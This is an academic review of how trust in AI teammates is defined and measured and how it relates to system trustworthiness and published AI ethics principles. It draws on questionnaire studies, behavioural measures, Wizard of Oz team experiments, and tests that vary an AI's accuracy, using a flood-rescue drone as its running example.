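# Trust in AI Teammates, the Trustworthiness of the System, and Stated AI Ethics Principles

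## What do trust, trustworthiness and AI ethics principles mean?

In human-AI teaming, an AI system has its own role in a team, and the people in the team depend on its work. Psychologists, engineers and philosophers study how much people trust such systems and whether they have good reason to. Companies, governments and research institutes have also published AI ethics principles, which are commitments on matters like fairness, transparency and accountability meant to guide how people build and use AI. The organizations that publish them often hope to earn public trust. Their success depends partly on what "trust" means, and writers in this field use the word in several senses.

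A medic, a boat pilot and an AI agent might search a town together after a flood. The agent flies a drone over the streets, looks for people in the images and marks each building as occupied or empty. The two rescuers cannot check every building, so they rely largely on these marks to decide where to send the boat. ARLIS (2022), a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, described a similar scene in a report on AI in teams. In *Towards Ethical AI*, Schelble, Lopez and colleagues (2022) ran forty teams of two people and one autonomous teammate through simulated missions.

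The medic's trust is an attitude. She expects the agent to help her reach survivors, in conditions where it might fail and people would die if it did. Her trust is based on perceived trustworthiness, which is her judgement of the agent and the people behind it. That judgement is about the agent's actual trustworthiness, meaning the properties that would make her right to trust it. Suppose the agent spots nine people in ten by daylight and six in ten after dark, and the medic has only worked with it by day. At midnight her attitude is the same as it was at noon, but her judgement is badly wrong. Reliance is an action. If she has the boat pass a house because the agent marked it as empty, she has relied on the agent, whatever she feels about it.

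How much people rely on an agent can differ from how much they trust it. The medic may follow marks she doubts because the water is rising and she has no time for anything better. The pilot may trust the agent but still stop at a house because he saw a light there. *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* (2024) cites recent meta-analyses that challenge the assumed link between people's attitudes and their reliance.

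### Two definitions of trust

AI researchers cite two papers most often for a definition of trust, according to *Trust Us*, which analyzes both. The older paper, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), is about people at work. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that this party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control it. The paper distinguishes this willingness from the later act of taking the risk. It also distinguishes trust from predictability, since employees can predict that a boss will punish whoever brings bad news without trusting that boss with bad news.

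In their model, a person's trust depends on a general propensity to trust others and on how that person sees the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a colleague may deserve trust to do an analysis but not to deal with a client. Benevolence is the extent to which the other party wants to do the truster good for reasons other than profit. Integrity is the truster's perception that the other party follows principles the truster finds acceptable.

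That definition of integrity matters for AI ethics because it has two parts. When a developer publishes its principles, people can decide whether they find them acceptable, but they need other evidence to judge whether the developer keeps to them. As such evidence, Mayer and colleagues listed consistent past behaviour, credible third-party reports, and how well actions match words. They also expected integrity to matter most at the start of a relationship, before the truster has learned much about the other's benevolence. If this carries over to AI, principles should influence new users more than experienced ones.

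Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, started from machines and defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person faces uncertainty and is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or an automated system. They preferred attitude to willingness because beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only when circumstances allow. An operator may trust a system but never find the time to switch it on. *Trust Us* combines the two definitions by treating willingness as the result of weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. So the medic, with the same attitude in both cases, may be willing to skip a toolshed that the agent marked as empty but unwilling to skip a school.

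Lee and See also translated the grounds of trust from people to machines.

| People (Mayer and colleagues) | Automation (Lee and See) | What the medic would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance: what the system does, and how reliably | How many people does the agent miss, and in what conditions? |
| Integrity | Process: how the system works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation | Does its way of detecting people work over flooded streets? |
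| Benevolence | Purpose: why the designers built it, and whether people use it as they intended | Did the designers build it for rescue work? |

The idea of ability applies easily to an AI system, but integrity and good intentions fit rather awkwardly. An algorithm that suits the situation has integrity only in a limited sense, and the good intentions behind a system belong to its designers. Philosophers will object to applying these two terms to a system.

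Lee and See also define the terms for calibration. Calibrated trust matches what the system can do, overtrust exceeds it, and undertrust, which they call distrust, falls short of it. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* overtrusted an automated navigation system and failed to step in when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills undertrusted automated controllers and rejected them when they could have helped.

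### When trust is warranted

"Trustworthiness" also has two meanings. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* that some researchers use it for an objective attribute of the trusted party and others for somebody's perception of that attribute. The factors in Mayer and colleagues' model are perceptions. But perceptions can be wrong, and we need a word for the attribute itself to describe how they are wrong.

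*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) ties the objective sense to a contract, meaning any particular behaviour that the user expects of the system. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A person trusts the system to keep the contract if they see it as trustworthy to that contract and accept the risk of depending on it. The question "Do you trust this AI?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a contract. The search agent may be trustworthy to find people by day, but not to find them at night or to keep the footage of their homes private. Even a classifier that is no more accurate than a coin toss overall can deserve some trust if its errors follow a pattern and an explanation shows the user which cases it tends to get right.

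Trust is warranted, on their account, if it is caused by trustworthiness, so that changing the system's ability to keep the contract would change the user's trust. In their example of unwarranted trust, a user trusts a system because of its polished graphics. Good graphics and an accurate model tend to go together, because a developer with a large budget can pay for both. But this user would go on trusting the system even if someone quietly degraded the model. The trust is therefore unwarranted even while the model is good, and the user is simply lucky that it isn't betrayed.

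Jacovi and colleagues treat "calibrated" as another name for "warranted", but it is better to keep the terms separate. A medic who trusts the agent because she likes its crisp maps may happen to trust it exactly as much as it deserves, in which case her trust is calibrated but unwarranted. To detect this, one would have to change the agent's accuracy and see whether her trust changed, since comparing the two on a single afternoon would show only that they match.

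Warranted trust could come from following the system's reasoning and finding it sound. Failing that, a user can rely on the system's behaviour, as seen in use, in test results or through an expert's verdict, but such trust is only as good as the tests. For example, testing the search agent on daylight footage shows very little about how it performs at night.

### Teammates and tools

A pilot's safety can depend on an autopilot, or on an autonomous drone that flies alongside as wingman. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) expect the pilot to accept the autopilot without hesitation but balk at relying on the drone. Pilots set an autopilot's heading and altitude much as they might choose a floor in a lift, and can easily verify what it does. With the drone, they have to cede control and believe that it will support them throughout the mission. Lyons and colleagues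 use "automation" for a system that does a narrow, preprogrammed task, and "autonomous" for one that makes decisions, adapts and directs its own actions towards a goal. They concede that the distinction depends on the observer, since both kinds of system run on algorithms.

Autonomy alone does not make a machine a teammate. Lyons and colleagues mention a warehouse cart that plans its own work and steers around people but has no apparent social relationship with them, and the robot seal Paro, which draws warm responses from people but has no autonomy. Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, reviewed the research and found no consistent definition of a human-AI team. They give a central place to an earlier list by O'Neill and colleagues, in which the machine has high agency, communicates, conveys its intent, develops a shared picture of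 the task with the people, and works interdependently with them. But they object that this list puts the machine's capabilities ahead of the mutual support that makes a team.

The search agent is a teammate by these standards if it chooses its own search pattern, tells the rescuers what it is about to do and adjusts to their reports. As it does more of this, the medic is less able to predict its behavior from a manual and has to judge it more as she would a colleague.

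### AI ethics principles

Someone working with an AI teammate may judge it partly by its maker, including any ethics principles the maker has published. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023) draws on a 2020 analysis by Fjeld and colleagues, who compared 36 documents setting out AI ethics principles and found eight themes: fairness and non-discrimination, privacy, safety and security, human control of technology, transparency and explainability, accountability, the promotion of human values, and professional responsibility.

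Ways of checking such commitments vary a lot. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, sorted the Australian government's eight principles, which overlap heavily with these themes. They treat fairness, privacy and reliability as qualities of software, which engineers can design for and sometimes measure. They treat transparency, accountability and contestability (a timely way for people to challenge what an AI system has done to them) as matters of governance. They also separate trustworthiness from trust for each principle. For contestability, trustworthiness depends on whether a process for challenging a decision exists, while trust depends on whether a person believes there is such a process and thinks well of whoever runs it. Either can exist without the other, since a developer could set up an excellent appeals process that no user has heard of, or advertise one that has no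 staff.

Duenser and Douglas suggest several ways in which principles might lead to trust. Users may take commitments to privacy or fairness as a sign that the developer shares their values, which could foster an emotional kind of trust. Accountability and transparency may give people grounds for a more calculating kind. People may also take any principle as a sign that the developer follows procedures, and trust those procedures. These are reasonable conjectures, but Duenser and Douglas found little evidence for them in the 172 papers they reviewed. They also note that AI developers face few legal or professional penalties for breaking their principles, so the principles may do little to control what developers do.

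### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to talk of trusting AI at all. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the philosophical debate, starts from the general view that trust is reliance plus some extra factor. People rely on a shelf to hold their books, and they are annoyed if it gives way, but the shelf has not betrayed them. A popular candidate for the extra factor is the trusted party's goodwill. On this account, a machine can be reliable but never trustworthy, because it has no goodwill. The European Commission's expert group on AI took the opposite view, which Mark Ryan's article "In AI We Trust", summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, firmly rejects. The objection is partly practical, because talking of machines as moral agents gives developers a chance to deny responsibility for what they built.

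In *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, Al rejects the notion of human-AI trust but sets out some counterarguments. One is that some people do experience trust towards AI systems, so a philosopher who rules it out denies an attitude they have. Another is that people also trust animals and institutions, so being non-human cannot be the obstacle. *Keep Trusting* takes a middle position, that trust in AI and trust between people share a conceptual core but are distinct notions.

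The argument from experience shows that the attitude exists, but not whether it is appropriate. That is enough for psychologists, who can study what the medic's attitude responds to without first deciding whether a drone deserves it.

Duenser and Douglas offer a neater reply, the "duality of trust", in which people rely on the technology and trust its supplier. Benevolence and integrity are then expected of the supplier, which can have them. The people who built the search agent may wish the medic well, even though the agent does not. The distinction also explains how someone can use a product every day and distrust the company that makes it. Trust in the supplier can also carry over to the technology, since people who know little about AI often know the brand and extend their feelings about the firm to the new system. This complicates research, because a medic who reports that she trusts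 the agent may be reporting her opinion of its maker. The reply also suits a finished product better than an adaptive teammate, whose behaviour in the field the supplier may not have foreseen.

### "Trustworthy" as a word for everything good

Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, examined roughly 100 AI ethics guidelines and found that they tied trustworthiness to transparency, safety, accountability, privacy, fairness, environmental well-being and, in one case, women's economic empowerment. No single principle was consistently treated as what makes AI trustworthy. Reinhardt objects that the word has become an umbrella term for whatever people consider good, and risks becoming a buzzword that researchers can't use. The guidelines also rarely address conflicts between principles. For example, nobody can have both full transparency and full privacy about the same entity,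 and without an order of priority, a developer can pick whichever principle is convenient.

Reinhardt also faults the guidelines for treating trust as something the trusted party can bring about, when the other person has to grant it. People may refuse to trust a system that deserves it, and they trust a voice assistant more readily because it sounds human, although that is no evidence that it is trustworthy. Reinhardt concludes that society may need institutionalised distrust, such as binding standards and mandatory audits, rather than more trust in AI.

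This objection seems right when "trustworthy" is used as an overall grade. It has much less force once somebody names the contract, because anyone with a drone can test a claim like "trustworthy to find people after dark". Naming contracts does not resolve the conflicts, though. Somebody still has to decide, for example, whether an agent should film through bedroom windows, which will find more survivors but protect privacy less.

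### Three links

The popular idea that ethics principles build trust in AI runs together three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- Trustworthiness to trust: if the agent gets better or worse at its work, does the medic's trust move with it?
- Principles to trust: does she trust the agent more because its developer has published ethics principles, when the agent itself is the same?
- Principles to trustworthiness: does an agent behave any better because its developer has published them?

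A developer can earn warranted trust by adopting principles if they improve its systems and people's trust responds to the improvement. But principles can also raise trust without improving the systems, as the crisp maps did. Simple correlations will not distinguish these cases, since a rich developer can afford both an accurate model and an ethics office to write the principles.

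## How is trust in an AI teammate measured?

To find out whether the medic's trust follows the search agent's trustworthiness, a researcher has to measure both. The agent's accuracy is fairly easy to measure by comparing its marks with what the rescuers find in the houses. Trust is harder to measure because it is an attitude, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers ask people about it in questionnaires and interviews, or infer it from what people do, and the results don't always agree.

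### Questionnaires

About 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires, according to an estimate cited in *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024). The most popular questionnaire predates nearly all the systems that people now rate with it. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) developed it for the US Air Force in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, and a journal version followed in 2000. People rate its twelve statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven of them express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive".

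The developers began with words that people link to trust and looked at which ones clustered. Expert reviewers for a database of scales at George Mason University object that the developers never reported how they turned those words into statements, and that it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements themselves.

*Towards an empirically determined scale of trust in computerized systems* criticized earlier questionnaires for not distinguishing trust from distrust, but concluded that the two were opposite ends of a single dimension because people who rated one highly tended to rate the other low. Many researchers therefore reverse the scale's five distrust ratings and average all twelve ratings. Suppose the medic gives every trust and distrust statement a 5, because the agent is good at finding people but its reports sometimes leave out its mistakes. Her distrust ratings become 3s after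 the reversal, and her average is about 4.2. A pilot who has no opinion and circles 4 every time gets 4.0, almost the same score, even though the medic has strong and conflicting views.

Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 people observe interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rate them on the scale. Treating trust and distrust as a single dimension fit the ratings poorly, and the fit became acceptable only when they were treated as two. The distinction matters for calibration because an untrustworthy system warrants active distrust, while a low trust score may only mean that someone is undecided. Yet only 6% of papers on human-AI interaction measure distrust.

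Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that the scale also skews ratings upwards. This bias matters less when a researcher compares two groups who fill in the same form than when the researcher reads a high score as a sign of overtrust. In more than half of all publications, researchers also reword the questionnaires they borrow, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence", and few check whether the new version still works.

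*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a study of how people judge whether AI answers are true, used a version of a shorter, three-statement scale: "I could trust the AI tool", "I was confident in the AI tool" and "The AI tool was reliable". The first two statements are about the person's attitude, but the third is about the tool, so the average mixes trust with perceived trustworthiness. Respondents may not separate the two anyway, since people in another 2026 study rated them nearly identically.

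The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, developed for robots, is more useful for questions about ethics. Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* that Ullman and Malle analysed how words describing trustworthiness related to one another and found four groups. "Reliable" and "competent" make up the capacity part of the measure, and "ethical" and "sincere" the moral part. A researcher could use it to see whether a developer's privacy pledge raises the search agent's moral ratings without changing its capacity ratings. However, these are ratings of perceived trustworthiness, so the medic could rate the agent highly on all four and still be unwilling to rely on it when a life is at risk. Calling a drone sincere is also a little odd, although Tielman and colleagues think the measure shows that people do often see artificial agents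 in such terms.

Studies using scales designed for AI have not settled which qualities people can tell apart. Choung and colleagues (2023) wrote eleven items based on Mayer and colleagues' ability, benevolence and integrity. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) retested this scale. Two qualities count as distinct if each is more closely tied to its own items than to the other quality. Benevolence and integrity fell well short of this standard, because they correlated at 0.97 with each other, while the ties to their own items were 0.81 and 0.90. The study therefore merged them into "human-like trust", as Choung and colleagues had done, and kept "functionality trust" separate. So a researcher using this scale could not tell whether published principles make a developer's AI seem principled or merely kind.

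Both parts of the scale had excellent reliability, at 0.94 and 0.95 out of 1, meaning that each person tended to answer the items consistently. Researchers can easily achieve this by asking much the same question several times, and it doesn't show that the items measure trust.

Newer scales also cover more topics. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) started with fourteen items, including some on warmth, emotional understanding, and whether the system gives sources that users can trace. The addition of traceable sources seems especially valuable, because users who can trace a source can check whether an answer deserves trust.

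### What people do

Some researchers measure trust by observing behaviour instead of using a questionnaire. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Scharowski, 2024) gives the example of Lai and Tan, who in 2019 defined trust as the percentage of cases in which people follow the machine's prediction. This measures reliance, so the medic who follows the agent's marks because the water is rising would get a high trust score even without trusting the agent.

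The simplest behavioural measure is how often a person's final choice agrees with the AI's. This includes cases in which the person would have made the same choice anyway. To exclude them, researchers can ask for the person's answer first, show the AI's, and count how often the person switches. Tielman and colleagues point out that both measures need tasks with one clear choice and a clear right answer, which leaves out much of what teammates do.

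Measures of delegation and monitoring suit teamwork better. A researcher could record whether the medic leaves the north bank entirely to the agent, or how often the pilot looks at the drone's video. But the medic may delegate because she is exhausted rather than because she trusts the agent, and the pilot may stop looking because he is busy steering.

Even a perfect record of when people relied on an AI must be interpreted carefully. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions, 70 of them correctly, and two people each decide which answers to accept.

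| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 70 | 66 (94%) | 49 (70%) |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 30 | 24 (80%) | 21 (70%) |
| All answers accepted, out of 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Good decisions (right answers accepted plus wrong ones rejected) | 72 | 58 |

B accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, so B does no better than choosing at random, even though B looks perfectly calibrated for accepting 70% of the answers from an AI that is right 70% of the time. A accepts too many answers overall but is slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Someone who accepted every answer would make 70 good decisions. A makes two more than that, and B makes twelve fewer.

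Some mistakes are worse than others. A accepts three more wrong answers than B and rejects 17 fewer right ones, so B does better if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 5.7 times as bad as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true in a flood, where accepting a wrong answer loses a life and rejecting a right one wastes ten minutes. But then both A and B would do better to reject every answer and search every house, if they had the time.

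### The calibration gap

Calibration can be written as a subtraction. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that estimates the user's trust and its own trustworthiness during a conversation, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and tracks the difference:

calibration gap = trust estimate − trustworthiness estimate

The program classes the user as overtrusting if the gap is above a chosen threshold, undertrusting if it is below the negative of that threshold, and calibrated if it is in between. When the gap crosses the threshold, the program shows a warning and prompts the language model to respond, for example with an explanation or a correction.

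If acceptance estimates trust and accuracy estimates trustworthiness, person A has a gap of 0.90 − 0.70 = +0.20 and person B has a gap of zero. At a threshold of 0.1, the program would warn A but not B, even though B is the one who can't tell good answers from bad.

Ding and colleagues use richer estimates than these. They combine the user's acceptances and rejections, weighted at about 85%, with self-reported ratings, weighted at about 15%, so their "trust estimate" mostly measures reliance. To estimate the system's trustworthiness, an observer marks events as good or bad for trustworthiness and rates their severity. The program converts each mark into three shares: evidence that the system is trustworthy, evidence that it is untrustworthy, and an undecided remainder. The trustworthiness estimate is the first share plus half the remainder. A single failure of maximum severity gives shares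 of about 0.05, 0.50 and 0.44, for an estimate of about 0.28. These figures depend on constants the designers chose and on an observer's opinion, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the marks do not measure the quality of the output.

They ran the chatbot in hiring, financial and legal scenarios, and logged 144 steps over fifteen sessions. They observed corrections in six cases, and these narrowed the gap every time. But the trustworthiness estimate started from a general benchmark rather than from evidence about the task, and setting stricter thresholds for riskier situations did not make the program respond in line with the risk. They attribute both faults to subtracting one number from another, and recommend comparing the underlying evidence instead. The example of Person B supports this recommendation.

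The subtraction is even more doubtful when researchers measure trust with a questionnaire. Tielman and colleagues ask whether it makes sense to compare a questionnaire score with a trustworthiness number. Nobody knows what rating on a seven-point scale corresponds to 70% accuracy in a drone. Researchers can avoid the problem by varying the accuracy and checking whether the ratings change with it, as in the test for warranted trust.

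### Checking at a price

If checking a teammate's work takes time or other resources, a person who chooses not to check is trusting that the work is right. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) uses this choice to measure trust. The study looks at AI agents' trust in each other, so its results aren't evidence about human trust in AI, but the same method could be used to study people.

Four agents play an escape game in which each knows one part of a password. Three run on the model under test, and the fourth follows a script that determines whether its part is right. An agent can pay a coin to see a teammate's puzzle and solve it itself, or it can volunteer a complete password. A correct password frees every surviving agent, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers in a round, one agent dies at random, so taking more rounds to check is also risky.

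Some models check often no matter who their teammates are, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games, and measured trust as the drop in checking. With a scripted teammate that was always right, memory reduced Claude Opus 4.6's checks from 4.9 per game to 1.3 and GPT-5.1's from 2.8 to 0.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, from 6.2 to 5.7. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed more trust than GPT-5.4-mini, because its checks fell from 5.3 to 2.2 while GPT-5.4-mini's fell only from 1.9 to 1.2. A raw count would make GPT-5.4-mini look more trusting because it made fewer checks.

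The drop covers checks on all teammates, so it doesn't measure trust in the scripted agent alone. To measure that, Chen recorded the share of checks that went to the scripted agent's puzzle. After that agent failed once early on, the share rose from 7% to 48% for GPT-5.1. For Opus, which checked the whole team, it stayed at about 24%.

A similar experiment with people might deduct a minute from the medic's search time each time she replays the drone's footage, and compare her with rescuers who have never worked with the drone. Replays would still be an imperfect measure of trust, since a medic with plenty of time may check an agent she trusts completely.

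In *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering*, Melo (2026) proposes "trust calibration time", the time and effort a developer needs to reach an informed judgement about an AI's suggestion. It includes reading the change, running tests and weighing alternatives. Very short times may mean that developers approve code they haven't reviewed, while very long times may mean that the code is hard to understand or poorly justified. Ideally, developers would decide quickly on safe, well-explained changes and slowly on risky ones.

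This is a proposal, and Melo's example uses hypothetical values. Time alone is ambiguous, because an expert who immediately spots a flawed suggestion and a novice who accepts it without checking might both take ten seconds. To tell them apart, researchers would need to plant some faulty suggestions and record which ones the developers catch.

### Interviews and focus groups

Questionnaires can only cover what their writers thought to include. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) gathered 63 items from existing scales, then used twelve interviews and two focus groups to look for content those scales had missed. The interviews continued until they stopped producing new themes.

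Interviews can also reveal what people have in mind when they answer. Someone who rates an AI teammate 3 may be thinking of a chatbot that once made up a reference, or of a robot in a film. But a few interviews can't show how common a view is, and the people in these interviews were 26 on average. In a focus group, a confident speaker can sway the others. People may also be wrong about their own reasons, so the medic might sincerely credit the agent's accuracy when the crisp maps won her over.

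### Trust in a team

*Shaping a multidisciplinary understanding of team trust in human-AI teams* (2024), by Ulfert, Georganta and colleagues, sets out a framework that separates a person's trust in the AI member, in the other human members and in the team as a whole. These can differ. For example, the medic may distrust the search agent but still trust the team because she knows the pilot double-checks every empty house.

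Georganta and Ulfert tested how people's trust in a teammate changes when they believe it is an AI. They distinguish cognitive trust, which is confidence in the teammate's competence and reliability, from affective trust, which comes from emotional ties and a belief that the teammate cares.

In *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates* (2024), Georganta and Ulfert asked 127 people to imagine working for a publisher and planning a book tour with four colleagues. In the scenario, Dawn replaced the team's data analyst. Everyone read the same profile of Dawn's skills, awards and feedback, but 59 people were told that Dawn was an AI and 68 that Dawn was human. On a five-point scale, participants rated the AI lower on perceived trustworthiness (3.75 against 4.02) and affective trust, but about the same on cognitive trust.

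They found no difference in trust behaviour either, but their measure of it was weak. Participants chose how the team should handle two situations, for example whether the supervisor should assign tasks, members should pick their own, or everyone should decide together. None of these options involves relying on Dawn specifically. The average score was 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 4, so most people chose options at the low end, and the choices hardly correlated with any of the questionnaire scores.

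In *Would you trust an AI team member?* (2024), Georganta and Ulfert had people work in pairs, as a designer and a software developer, to plan a fitness app by text chat. Each had information the other needed. The researchers told some designers that the developer was an AI and others that it was a human. A second experiment added a marketing expert to make teams of three. The table gives average trust in the AI or human teammate.

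| Experiment | Cognitive trust: AI / human | Affective trust: AI / human |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined team, 127 people | 4.24 / 4.28 | 3.58 / 4.02 (significant) |
| 247 pairs, designers' ratings | 3.95 / 4.25 (significant) | 3.40 / 3.51 |
| 106 teams of three, ratings by the other two members | 3.93 / 3.95 | 3.21 / 3.44 |

The AI label lowered affective trust in the first experiment, cognitive trust in the second and neither in the third. The simplest explanation is that the label has a small effect that these scales don't detect consistently. Each result could also have its own explanation. For example, people may warm to a colleague only after a conversation, and a second human may make an AI colleague seem less strange.

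Georganta and Ulfert's main analysis of the pairs calls for some caution. They report that the AI label lowered perceived trustworthiness, which in turn lowered trust in the teammate, with an indirect effect of −0.13. However, the simple correlation they report between the label and perceived trustworthiness is 0.01. They also checked whether the answers grouped as the theory predicts, and the results missed two of the three thresholds they had adopted.

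Trust in the whole team did not differ significantly between teams with and without an AI in either experiment. Among the pairs, it averaged 3.80 with an AI and 4.00 without. The designers with an AI teammate identified less with their team but performed just as well.

Team trust is supposed to be shared, so the researchers averaged the two human members' ratings in each team of three and checked whether this was justified. Teammates agreed closely on one index (0.88, where 0.70 is enough), but on another their ratings were not significantly more alike than those of people in different teams. This can happen when nearly everyone gives high ratings, and the average here was 4.25 out of 5. The team average may therefore reflect two people who were each fairly content rather than a belief they formed together.

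Some items also suit an AI poorly. For example, the team scale includes the statement "My team is usually considerate of one another's feelings". It is hard to know what a person means by agreeing with this when a third of the team is an AI.

### When a person plays the AI

In the fitness-app experiments, a human participant in another location played the software developer, while the designer believed that the messages came from a machine. Many studies of human-AI teams use this approach, called the Wizard of Oz method. Georganta and Ulfert chose it because AI could not yet hold a natural conversation and technical faults would have made the teams hard to compare.

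The researchers trained every software developer to write like a chatbot, including those presented as human. This was good design because the label "human" or "AI" should then be the main difference between the groups. They had to drop two teams because the developer presented as an AI gave their real name.

The label may also have changed the conversations. The people who played the AI trusted their partners less (3.57) than developers in the all-human pairs trusted theirs (3.85). Doubts about an AI's competence cannot explain this difference, because the people playing the AI knew their partners were human. Perhaps playing a machine made them feel more distant, or perhaps the designers treated them more coldly. In either case, the designers' lower trust may reflect a different conversation as well as a prejudice against AI.

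Studies in which a hidden person plays the AI can show how people respond when they believe a teammate is an AI. They can't show whether people trust today's agents as much as those agents deserve, because the teammate was a student following scripted guidelines. People also make different mistakes from language models, which may invent a fact in perfect prose, without the hesitation that people have learned to notice in colleagues. Most participants had never worked with an AI teammate, so they may have imagined quite different things, whereas many people now have firm views from daily use.

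Georganta and Ulfert expect that recent chatbots will let researchers study teams with real AI members. These chatbots will bring back the unpredictable errors that the method was meant to exclude, and experimenters will have to record them. But researchers need those errors to test whether trust follows trustworthiness, because the errors are part of what participants should be responding to.

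## Does trust follow how well the system performs?

Since 2025, several experiments have tested whether people's trust follows an AI's accuracy, with mixed results. Part of the difficulty is that someone like the medic has to infer the search agent's accuracy from marks on a map and, some of the time, from what she sees inside the houses.

### How people judge what they cannot see

In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues divide this judgement into steps with their Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which they adapted from psychologists' accounts of how people judge one another. For example, someone might meet a talkative stranger in colourful clothes and decide that the stranger is an extravert, inferring a hidden trait from visible cues. The medic judges the agent in much the same way, and her cues might include the accuracy figures in the manual,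 the agent's explanations, the look of the screen and a colleague's opinion.

Schlicker and colleagues define a system as trustworthy for a person to the extent that it meets that person's standards for the task. A diagnostic system with 85% accuracy might be good enough for a novice, who would do worse alone, while an expert might want 95%. Oddly, this means a system becomes more trustworthy when someone expects less of it. But in their model, the system's characteristics, such as its accuracy on a given set of cases, don't depend on anyone's expectations.

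For the medic to judge the agent accurately, four conditions have to hold.

| Condition | Whose side it is on | How it could fail for the medic |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: the cue is a good sign of trustworthiness | The system's | She goes by the agent's pleasant voice, which an agent could have however many people it misses |
| Availability: the person can get at the cue | The system's | Nobody has tested the agent after dark, so there are no night figures |
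| Detection: the person notices the cue | The person's | The manual gives night figures, but she has no time to read it |
| Utilisation: the person interprets the cue and weighs it properly | The person's | She reads the night figures but gives more weight to three people the agent found this morning |

A failure at any one of these points spoils the judgement. Suppose the medic goes only by how quickly an agent marks each house. If speed correlates at 0.5 with accuracy across agents, and her judgement correlates at 0.6 with speed, then her judgement correlates with accuracy at only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Even if she judged speed perfectly, the correlation would rise only to 0.5, so to do better she would need a cue that is more strongly correlated with accuracy.

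Schlicker and colleagues also suggest how the judgement turns into trust. They treat a person's standards as a list of requirements. The medic ticks those she thinks the agent meets, crosses out those she thinks it fails, and leaves blank those she doesn't know about. She trusts the agent once enough of the list is ticked, and someone with a more trusting disposition needs fewer ticks. Acting on that trust has a separate threshold, which rises with the risk. The real process is messier than counting, since a single cue, or the order in which cues arrive, can change the overall judgement. For example, an early error tends to affect the judgement more than the same error later.

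They also distinguish an accurate judgement from a justified one. The medic who has only worked with the agent by day may have noticed every available cue and weighed each one sensibly. Her trust at midnight is then justified but inaccurate. She needs somebody to test the agent at night and show her the results, since telling her to be more careful wouldn't help.

The model is a theory that Schlicker and colleagues did not test in an experiment. So many of its conditions can fail that it could fit almost any result. It is more useful for diagnosing why trust doesn't follow accuracy, because we can ask which condition failed.

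### Changing the accuracy

*Human or Machine?* (Bailey, 2025) directly tested the link between performance and trust with a geography game. Each of 44 participants led a team with one human and one AI teammate, both of whom gave scripted answers. In each of 30 rounds, the participant had 90 seconds to work out where a picture came from. The AI was right in 90% of rounds for half the participants and in 60% for the rest. The human teammate was right in only 30%. The correct answer appeared after every round, so participants could see how often each teammate was right.

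Bailey also varied the AI's manner. Half of each group had a plain AI that only stated its answer. The other half had "Pixie", whose messages were warm and expressed enthusiasm about joining the team. In the table, influence runs from 0 (the human teammate influenced the participant's answer most) to 100 (the AI did).

| Group (11 people each) | Participants' correct answers | Average influence of the AI | Trust at the end, compared with the plain 90% AI |
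|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AI, 90% accurate | 73% | 77 | – |
| Plain AI, 60% accurate | 46% | 62 | 1.5 points lower |
| Pixie, 90% accurate | 69% | 69 | the same |
| Pixie, 60% accurate | 54% | 65 | 0.5 points lower |

Participants rated their trust in the AI at the end of the game, and they trusted the accurate AI more (F(1,40) = 11.98, p = 0.001). The difference was about one standard deviation, which is a large effect. With only 22 people in each group, however, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.7 standard deviations.

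Both groups relied on the AI too little. Participants averaged about 71% correct with the accurate version and 50% with the less accurate one, but they would have got 90% and 60% if they had copied its answer every time.

The ratings participants gave after each round were also a poor guide to accuracy. On a scale from "terrible" to "perfect", they rated the human teammate's performance at an average of 71 to 77 out of 100, depending on the group, although this teammate was wrong in 70% of rounds. The plain AI that was right twice as often got 75. Participants gave these ratings just before they saw the correct answer, when a fluent wrong answer would have looked much like a correct one.

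In a second experiment, Bailey recruited 43 people for a similar game with the same two levels of accuracy. This time participants rated their trust in the AI in every round, and accuracy made no significant difference to their ratings (p = 0.48). Average trust was 63 to 65 for the AI that was right 90% of the time and 65 to 66 for the one that was right 60%.

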